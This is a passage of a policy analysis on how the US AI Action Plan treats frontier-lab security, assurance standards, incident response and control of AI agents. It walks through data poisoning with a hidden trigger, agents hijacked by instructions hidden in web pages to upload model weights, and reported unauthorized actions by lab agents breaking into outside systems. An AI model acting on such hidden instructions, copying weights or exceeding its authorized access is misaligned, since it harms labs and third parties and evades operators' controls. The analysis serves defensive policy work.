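The center changed its name again in autumn 2026, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six duties of June 2025 with little changed except the new term. The list still didn't mention protection of the labs, which the plan had added a year earlier.

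Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The arrangement might also get the center's findings to security decision-makers, as IFP wanted. But IFP also asked for a defined mission, and an informal arrangement can change whenever the people involved change.

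### Is it the right office to protect the labs?

One argument against giving the center a security role is its small budget. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. Those people would have to cover testing, foreign AI, standards and incident response before they got to lab security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal for regular penetration tests of every frontier lab could alone occupy most of them.

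The center also lacks authority. Its agreements are voluntary, so a lab could ignore its security recommendations. The Commerce Department has stronger powers and used them in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. That order restricted who could use the models but gave CAISI no control over how Anthropic guards the weights.

CAISI's defenders can answer that it wouldn't have to guard the labs alone. The plan has it share the lead with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community, which have the hackers and the classified information. CAISI is a civilian office that labs already know and that can't punish them, so a lab may find it easier to admit a weakness to CAISI than to the FBI. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, and has publicly asked policymakers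 to give it more money and support. Because CAISI is part of NIST, it can also turn what it learns from one lab into standards for all of them.

This answer is convincing for standards and for contact with the labs. It is weaker for threats from states, because the center would need to handle classified warnings, and Lutnick's list has it leading only unclassified tests. It also depends on the larger agencies involving the center, and they published their advisory on distillation without it.

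The center would probably be most useful for lab security if it kept to testing and told labs what the results mean for protection. It could publish a list of AI capability levels and the security level that goes with each, using RAND's scale or NIST's own controls, while the NSA passed the classified parts to cleared staff. The center would need permission to publish, a permanent director and some more money, but not a new law.

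Some of the oversight is going to private firms instead. The six companies that signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI in September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised controls to keep their models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Like most of the center's work, these commitments address what the models might do. An auditor with access to a lab's internal controls could also check how well the weights are protected, if the companies or the government asked.

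## Securing AI systems against tampering and failure

The plan uses "secure" in two senses. In the action on AI developers, it means protecting a company's secrets from hackers and dishonest staff. Under the heading "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications", it means that an AI system keeps working properly when someone tries to manipulate it. An auditor could find that a lab's weights are safe from theft without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the model.

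| | Theft | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A copy of the model, or the research behind it | A model that fails or misbehaves when it suits the attacker |
| Where the attack happens | The lab's servers, staff and suppliers | Training data, documents the model reads, users' prompts |
| Who suffers first | The lab | Whoever relies on the system |
| Main defences | Fewer people with access, encryption, limits on outgoing data | Tracing the data, hostile testing, monitoring in use |

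Theft and tampering overlap when an intruder gets into a lab, since someone who can copy a model may also be able to alter it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warned that hostile states with access to unreleased models could sabotage them. But protection against theft won't stop a lab from collecting poisoned data from the open web.

In the software industry, "secure by design" normally means that manufacturers build in protection before they sell a product. Christopher Covino, a researcher at IAPS, welcomed the plan's use of the idea because software companies had spent years putting features ahead of security. The two actions under the plan's secure-by-design heading are narrower: they concern the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and neither includes a request or requirement for the companies that make the models. The White House's short explanation refers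 to protecting the AI systems that the government relies on.

### How a hidden trigger gets into a model

The White House gives data poisoning as an example of the attacks it has in mind. If an army used AI to find missile launchers in satellite images, for instance, an adversary could corrupt the training data so that the system missed some of them.

1. The adversary publishes images of launchers with a small painted mark on the roof, labelled as lorries, where the developer is likely to collect training data.
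2. During training, the model learns to recognize launchers, and also learns that anything with the mark is a lorry.
3. The developer tests the model on ordinary images. None has the mark, so the model passes.
4. In a crisis, the adversary paints the mark on its real launchers, and the model misses them.

A language model can have a trigger too, such as a code word that makes it leave weaknesses in the software it writes. Testers are unlikely to find the word by guessing. If it has six letters, there are about 309 million possibilities, so a team that tried a million of them would have roughly a 0.3% chance of finding it.

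Attackers can also target a model after training. Many organizations let a model search their documents before it answers, so an attacker only has to plant a false document in the collection. *Before the IC Trusts AI*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that a model can then confidently give bad answers based on bad inputs. The White House also mentions privacy attacks, in which someone gets a model to reveal confidential training data.

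Many failures involve no attacker. In slides for a workshop on AI incidents, In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, separated deliberate attacks such as poisoning from unintentional failures such as user error and data drift, where the world changes until the training data no longer matches it. Both may at first appear to the user as a wrong answer.

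### The standard on AI assurance

AI assurance means showing that a system is fit for its purpose and safe enough for where people use it, and continuing to check it afterwards. The Defense Department already had frameworks and toolkits for this, and one of the plan's two secure-by-design actions is to "continue to refine" them with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Almost any new edition would satisfy that wording. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS wanted the department to go further and create test sites and guidance specifically for frontier models, which he said did not exist. He also wanted outside experts to supplement vendors' tests of their own products.

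The other recommended action, which is more definite, is for ODNI to publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI. The standard would come under an existing directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the previous director signed three days before President Trump took office. His administration kept it with technical amendments.

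The directive already requires intelligence agencies to audit their AI periodically, register every model and test for unexpected changes in performance. They must also judge whether a model could reveal classified data it has processed, which covers some privacy attacks. But the directive mostly covers privacy, bias, classification and accountability, and gives little detail on how to detect tampering. Regular performance tests would not catch a hidden trigger, because the model's performance doesn't change until someone activates the trigger. A standard could fill this gap by specifying how testers should attack a model and how agencies should check the origin of its data.

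Such a standard could also affect the labs indirectly. ICD 505 calls for minimum standards for documenting the data used to train AI that the agencies buy, at least where that data is synthetic or altered. A lab can record which data it generated and how, even though it can't trace every web page it trains on. The directive also calls for procedures for agencies to share information when a contractor's system shows security risks, so if one agency found a trigger in a commercial model, the others could learn of it.

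ODNI had apparently not published the standard by the summer of 2026. In March, MeriTalk's *ODNI Claims Progress in Largest-Ever IC Tech Modernization* reported that the office described its work on AI governance and standards as ongoing, and ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* gave much the same account in August. The public web page of the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* lists ethics principles and interim guidance on buying and using large AI models, but no assurance standard. ODNI may have issued one on internal networks, but that would not help companies learn what the agencies expect.

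IAPS had made a broader request, that NIST, CISA and the NSA write comprehensive standards for securing AI systems, including controls specific to AI agents. NIST has since started on part of this. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft that covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to each of these areas and ranks the measures by priority. It is for all kinds of organizations that use AI, a much wider audience than the agencies in the plan's two actions.

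### Research on sabotage

IAPS also wanted more research on preventing "model sabotage and tampering". It suggested broadening TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers run by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, to cover defences more fully. It proposed competitive programmes where teams from several sectors attack models at every stage from training to use, and AI security research centres at the Energy Department's national laboratories. It also asked for national vulnerability databases that cover AI flaws, which would help people share what such research finds.

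The plan's nearest equivalent is the DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

- Interpretability could help testers find a hidden trigger by examining how the model works inside, without having to guess the code word.
- Robustness means that a model gives the right answer even when someone has designed the input to fool it.
- Control limits the damage if the model misbehaves anyway, for example by requiring a person to approve its riskier actions.

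The White House justified the programme by saying that models are hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. It didn't mention sabotage. The Action Plan also makes the three subjects a priority for the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal AI research. IAPS had suggested listing critical AI security technologies there. The Action Plan includes a "hackathon" where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, but that is much less than hostile testing throughout a model's life.

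| Request from IAPS | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for securing AI systems, including agents | An assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Adopted with a different scope |
| Wider research on sabotage and hidden triggers | DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted with a different scope |
| Hostile testing throughout a model's life | A hackathon for academics | Adopted with a different scope |
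| AI security centres at the national laboratories | None | Left out |

Of all the government's work on manipulation, this research is the most likely to benefit the labs, because a method for finding triggers should work on commercial models as well as military ones. But the two meanings of "secure" can conflict here, because sending a model questions isn't enough for a thorough inspection. Inspectors also need access to the weights, which adds to the risk of theft. A lab could avoid most of this risk by having inspectors work on its own servers, under the same limits as its staff.

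### When a system fails

The plan's section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" also covers limiting the damage once something has gone wrong. It calls on NIST and CAISI to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment that incident response teams use, and it calls for changes to CISA's playbooks.

CISA's *Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* give federal civilian agencies standard procedures for responding to attacks on their networks. The White House wants the playbooks to take account of AI, and agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI and privacy officials and CAISI during an incident. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts the change among the plan's main cybersecurity measures. Labs do not have to follow the playbooks, and would benefit from them only as a model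 for their own. CISA doesn't appear to have released a version revised for AI.

NIST has made more visible progress. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quote the plan's text on incident response. A second set, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), examines how NIST might revise SP 800-61, its main guidance for response teams. Nelson pointed out that AI can play several roles in one incident. It may be the target, an attacker may use it to write convincing phishing messages, and the defender may use it to run a decoy.

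NIST has not yet released the revision. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cyberattacks that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. The second part would be the larger change, because NIST wrote the existing guidance for attacks, and an AI system can do harm without anyone breaking into it. Workshop participants worried that automated attacks and failing agents might outpace human responders.

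In its submission, IAPS proposed a Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats so that the government would be prepared for a crisis that affects several industries at once. After the plan came out, Covino suggested a group to coordinate the federal response to major AI incidents, like the existing one for cyberattacks. The plan contains neither, so the grade is *left out*. Better playbooks would help each agency with its own systems, but they would not settle who is in charge if one faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks on the same day.

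### Keeping control of AI agents

Anthropic requested a study of "highly agentic models" that would cover both control of the models and their security, the two meanings of "secure". It didn't explain why it chose the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence for the study, but the department has long experience guarding nuclear weapons work, and the intelligence agencies know a good deal about insider threats.

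Tampering and failure are worth studying together because an agent inside a lab has access that a thief would want. Suppose a lab lets an agent run experiments on its newest model. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, telling it to upload part of the weights, and the agent would do so with its own valid login. An agent might also copy the weights without any attacker. Ordinary access controls are a weak defence in both cases because the lab has already given the agent access.

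The plan has no such study. It includes research on AI control but does not discuss agents inside the labs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, which made the case for Anthropic's request much stronger. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents in training or testing between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

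If the White House had ordered the study in the plan, the agencies would have had almost a year to work on it before the break-in, though that might not have prevented many of the incidents. Anthropic mainly blamed its own incidents on operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, its test machines were connected to the internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, an error that a careful engineer with a checklist could have caught.

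Neither the Energy Department nor the Director of National Intelligence appears to have published such a study since. The closest official work is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents caused by AI agents. NIST presented it as progress on the plan's call for better incident response, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance's ten voluntary practices range from preparation to informing the government and the public, and include drills and independent auditors. It also advises labs to assess the risks before each training run or test, and to start only when their leadership is satisfied with the result. The agencies tell labs to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the labs' defences.

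The document introduces the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's rules or safeguards. The National Law Review explains that an agent counts as instructed if it follows an attacker's hidden instructions or has a deliberately planted backdoor. The definition therefore separates attacks from model misbehavior, which Anthropic wanted to study together. The separation makes sense for repairs, since an attack calls for a search of the network and a misbehaving model may need retraining. But in the first few hours a lab may see only an agent sending files to an unfamiliar address, and it would have to stop the agent before it knew which kind of incident it was.

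The TechRadar article also objects that the practices are for labs, not the organizations their agents break into. It reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. The criticism is only partly fair, because one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But a victim that isn't told for that long needs its own way to detect the agent, and the article recommends that companies keep their activity logs where agents can't alter them.

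The practices mostly cover handling incidents that involve the agents labs have now. Anthropic wanted the agencies to look ahead to security that "may become appropriate" as models act more independently. Some of that security may have to be built into hardware. Labs that wait for an incident before deciding what they need will probably have to rely on software controls until the hardware is ready, and agents are getting better at finding gaps in those controls.

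## Whether the submissions shaped the plan

The submitters made 21 main proposals on lab security, and the plan has a matching action for ten of them. Only two of the ten are close enough to count as *adopted*. The table leaves out the requests for faster permits and more power, and most requests about testing models, where submitters got more of what they wanted.

| Proposal | Submitter | Closest action in the plan | Grade |
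|---|---|---|---|
| Government help with lab security in general | Anthropic | Collaborate with leading AI developers | Adopted |
| Top priority for intelligence on rival AI | Anthropic | Prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Adopted |
| Joint monitoring of rivals with labs and Five Eyes partners | Anthropic | The same action, for federal bodies only | Adopted with a different scope |
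| Unclassified channel for threat warnings | Anthropic | AI-ISAC for critical infrastructure | Adopted with a different scope |
| Security standards for AI clusters | Anthropic, IAPS | Standards for military and intelligence data centres | Adopted with a different scope |
| Pilot SL4 cluster | IFP | The same standards | Adopted with a different scope |
| Help with personnel screening | IFP | The words "insider threats" in the action on AI developers | Adopted with a different scope |
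| Research against model sabotage | IAPS | DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Adopted with a different scope |
| Third-party national security audits | Center for AI Policy | Government tests of frontier models | Adopted with a different scope |
| Security requirements for data centres abroad | OpenAI | Security requirements for export packages | Adopted with a different scope |
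| Classified channel or briefings | Anthropic, IAPS, OpenAI | None | Left out |
| Faster clearances for lab staff | Anthropic | None | Left out |
| Monitoring pilot for lab networks | IAPS | None | Left out |
| Priority for intelligence on attacks against AI companies | IAPS | None | Left out |
| Critical infrastructure sector for AI | IAPS | None | Left out |
| Standards for confidential computing | Anthropic | None | Left out |
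| Hardware research for SL4 and SL5 | IAPS, IFP | None | Left out |
| Study of security for highly agentic models | Anthropic | None | Left out |
| Security commitments in return for permits and power | IFP | Keep foreign adversaries' technology out | Left out |
| Security conditions in federal procurement | Anthropic | Buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias | Left out |
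| Penetration tests as a condition of contracts and leases | ARI | None | Left out |

The two requests the plan adopted are general, and agencies could at least start on them with existing staff and money. Another eight measures in the plan match a request but differ in scope. Four of these benefit someone other than the labs, such as operators of critical infrastructure or the military, and the other four keep part of the original idea in a weaker form. None of the ten matches requires a lab to protect its own sites in the United States.

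Most of the 11 proposals that the White House left out were more specific than those it adopted. Three would have put pressure on the labs through permits, purchasing or penetration tests. Another three would have given lab staff access to government secrets or let officials monitor a lab's network. Anthropic, IAPS and OpenAI all wanted classified information about threats, but the plan includes no action to provide it.

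### What a match can prove

On the day the White House released the plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. Its examples were mostly about subjects other than lab security, such as faster permits for data centres and power, fewer obstacles to government purchases of AI, and wider use of AI in defence. On lab security, it only welcomed stronger "security coordination". The plan adopted one of the eight requests in the submission's section on the labs, partly met three and left out four.

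Anthropic and IST both saw their views reflected in the plan. Anthropic ended its statement by crediting a "shared understanding" of AI, which could exist even if the White House had not read its submission. IST was "heartened" to find many of the issues it had raised.

A match is good evidence of influence only if the action would probably have been missing without the submission. Suppose the White House had an 80% chance of calling for cooperation with the labs on security if its drafters relied on Anthropic's submission, and a 60% chance if they never opened it. Finding the action in the plan then multiplies the odds of influence by 80/60, or about 1.3. For an unusual idea, such as IFP's prize for tamper-resistant enclosures, the chances might be 30% and 1%, and a match would multiply the odds by 30.

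These numbers are invented, but nearly all the plan's matches on lab security concern general ideas, and matches of that kind would barely change the odds that a submission shaped the plan. With more than 10,000 submissions and over 90 actions, many such matches would occur even if the submissions had no influence.

### Wording, unusual requests and older documents

The plan's action on AI developers shares no distinctive phrase with Anthropic's request, although the White House was free to copy text from the submissions. Anthropic wrote about "security protocols at frontier AI laboratories", while the White House wrote about enabling the private sector to protect "AI innovations".

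The plan's action on adversaries' AI shares text with Lutnick's list of duties for CAISI, but either could have come first, since a draft of the plan existed by late April. A lack of shared wording is also weak evidence against influence, because an idea can remain after its wording has been completely changed.

An idea is easier to trace if only one organization proposed it. Nobody can be sure that a request is unique among 10,068 submissions, but some proposals had distinctive names. Neither IFP's "Special Compute Zones" nor IAPS's Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats appears in the plan.

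The clearest trace of one organization's work in the plan concerns chips rather than labs. The plan calls for agencies to explore ways to check the location of advanced AI chips, to keep them out of countries of concern. A researcher at IAPS says that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on this idea in 2024. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, had also taken up the idea. If IAPS influenced the plan here, it was probably mainly through that report, which came out before the White House asked for proposals.

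Several of the plan's actions, such as the assurance standard for intelligence agencies and the sharing of AI vulnerabilities, continue older federal work. Helping AI companies against foreign spies also predates the submissions. President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services and to assist companies where necessary. It also ordered a review of intelligence priorities to help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI. IAPS asked for something very similar to this review, but the plan doesn't include it.

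The January 2025 infrastructure order is another possible source for the plan. The White House kept the order's offer of federal land for data centres but dropped its security terms.

The data centre standards probably trace back to RAND's 2024 report, because the White House's description of the attackers they should resist is close to RAND's definition of SL5. IFP and IAPS both used RAND's scale in their submissions, so a drafter could have taken the idea from any of the three.

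Common sources and independent agreement therefore explain the matches on lab security at least as well as the submissions do. Common sources are hard to separate from independent agreement because people who work on AI policy read the same reports. The law firm Steptoe, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, said parts of the plan would be "familiar to experts from the AI safety world". According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, even Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan endorsed the plan.

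### What the main drafter said

Wikipedia names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, as the plan's main staff drafter. MeriTalk reports that he joined the office in mid-April 2025, about a month after the deadline for submissions. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview by a host who works at IFP, Ball said that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published plan. If he started on 15 April and finished that draft on 30 April, he would have had to read about 670 submissions a day to read them all, though colleagues may have sorted them before he arrived.

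Ball said that many of the comments were very helpful and that some were "extremely useful". His example was specific advice on power for data centres, which taught him a good deal. He gave no example about lab security. He also said that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. On The Cognitive Revolution, he advised people entering policy jobs to arrive with their ideas nearly finished, because they won't have time to develop them in government.

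A submission is therefore more likely to have sharpened one of Ball's ideas than to have given him a new one. Organizations that published their proposals in 2024 had a better chance of reaching him than those that first did so in March 2025.

In an August podcast conversation, Ball said the White House had also turned down many great ideas from the public for the sake of "brevity and focus" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). He said the final text was missing nothing he cared deeply about, so if he wanted more on lab security, he did not feel strongly about it.

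Ball did not explain in these interviews why the labs got only one action, but his account of the process offers some clues. He said the plan lists two to six actions for each objective, all of which agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. Five of the plan's 30 headings have fewer than two actions, including the one on protecting AI developers. A rule against new spending would have ruled out a pilot SL4 cluster and probably a large programme of hardware research. It doesn't explain why the plan left out actions on clearances and classified warnings, which would cost much less.

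The agencies may be the better explanation for those. Between late April and July, Ball sent each agency the actions that concerned it and negotiated the wording, sometimes narrowing an action to fit the agency's staff and funding. He said every agency wanted to be named in every action. The action on AI developers involved the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Commerce and the intelligence agencies. Of these, the intelligence agencies would have cared most about anything involving classified information. Ball said he had barely worked with them and the plan's action on foreign AI projects, which depends on them, would be among the hardest to carry out.

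Negotiations like this tend to produce wording that everyone can accept, and the action on AI developers reads like an example of that. This is an inference, since Ball said he couldn't reveal what other officials had argued.

He may also have known too little about the labs to specify what kind of protection each one needed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that after four months in the White House, he didn't know much more about what happens inside the labs than the podcast's host did. Many rules limit how officials can question companies about private matters, and the labs couldn't describe their weaknesses in public submissions.

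Ball was much clearer about data centres. He told Statecraft that the new standards are for sites under contract to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, not "security regulation about private data centers", so the narrower scope was deliberate. He had heard people argue that private data centres might be more secure than classified ones, because the government doesn't update its standards and following them becomes a box-checking exercise. If that is right, extending today's government rules to the labs could waste their security teams' time. But Anthropic and IAPS had asked NIST for new standards, so the argument counts against their proposals only if NIST would also let those standards go out of date. Ball admitted that some parts of the plan are vague because the subjects needed more discussion than three months allowed.

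He discussed IFP's proposal to exchange federal land for security commitments in more detail than any other lab security proposal. He accepted that cybersecurity guarantees are "a real thing" and was more comfortable with IFP's version than with others, but objected that the government, as landlord, could attach any condition it likes to the lease. The January 2025 order supports his objection, because it included clean power and labour standards alongside the protection of weights. Congress could meet the objection by passing a law that limits the conditions to security.

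This is the best evidence that a lab security proposal got the main drafter's attention, and he didn't want to follow it. He may have known of it from IFP's earlier publications rather than its submission. The Energy Department was more receptive. In September 2025 it invited companies to propose AI data centres on Idaho National Laboratory land, and required every proposal to include a security plan.

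### How submitters and analysts judged the result

Anthropic criticized the plan over transparency rules for AI developers, which it found too thin, and over the administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It did not complain about the missing lab security measures, perhaps because it hoped to negotiate them with the agencies later.

IAPS said more about what the plan was missing. Christopher Covino called the action on AI developers "critical" because foreign adversaries could benefit from unreleased models and research. He wanted the agencies to add a federal programme for sharing threat information, specialist teams to test the labs' defences, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence. He also wanted clear roles for CISA and the NSA, and supported a bill requiring the NSA to develop a strategy to help secure the industry. Congress gave the NSA a similar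 task that December.

His colleague Cara Labrador argued that since the White House wanted to discourage burdensome state AI laws, it should support federal legislation that guards against model theft and sabotage, among other things. Without it, she argued, nobody would fill the gap left by the states.

In *Noteworthy* (2025), a passage-by-passage commentary on the plan by researchers at the think tank CNAS, Janet Egan expected adversaries to have more reason to steal American models as training costs rise and the American lead grows. She wrote that companies lack the intelligence they need to respond properly to sophisticated attackers, and that the action on AI developers would "play a key role" in closing that gap. This is more optimistic than the text justifies, since the action doesn't commit any agency to sharing intelligence. She also wanted data centre owners and operators to get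 this help, and thought mandatory requirements might be necessary in the longer term.

IST saw a conflict in the plan's first pillar, which promotes open models but also calls for protecting American innovations. It thought current frontier models might not yet need strict containment, but compared the risks of future ones to nuclear proliferation. The White House had left decisions about openness to developers, while IST wanted a national discussion about its limits.

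The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, was among the most satisfied. Its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* described one of its two submissions as the case for a light-touch "AI opportunity agenda". The institute praised the White House for including cybersecurity in all three pillars and for treating it as more than "a mere compliance exercise". It preferred flexible measures that fit the risk, and said the real challenge would be carrying them out. The three initiatives it singled out did not include the action on AI developers. Flexible help also depends on agencies offering it, and they may be short of staff or busy with other work.

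According to Wikipedia's summary, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the plan's tests of frontier models but saw no agreement on what should happen when a model proves dangerous, or on who decides. For example, the plan does not link test results to protection against theft.

Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security parts of the plan would get executive orders. The three orders President Trump signed with the plan dealt only with promoting AI. Marron expected that agencies with reduced budgets and staff would have to choose between tasks. Ball told Statecraft that agencies carry out only the provisions of executive orders that have deadlines. When the plan came out, its action on AI developers had no executive order or deadline.
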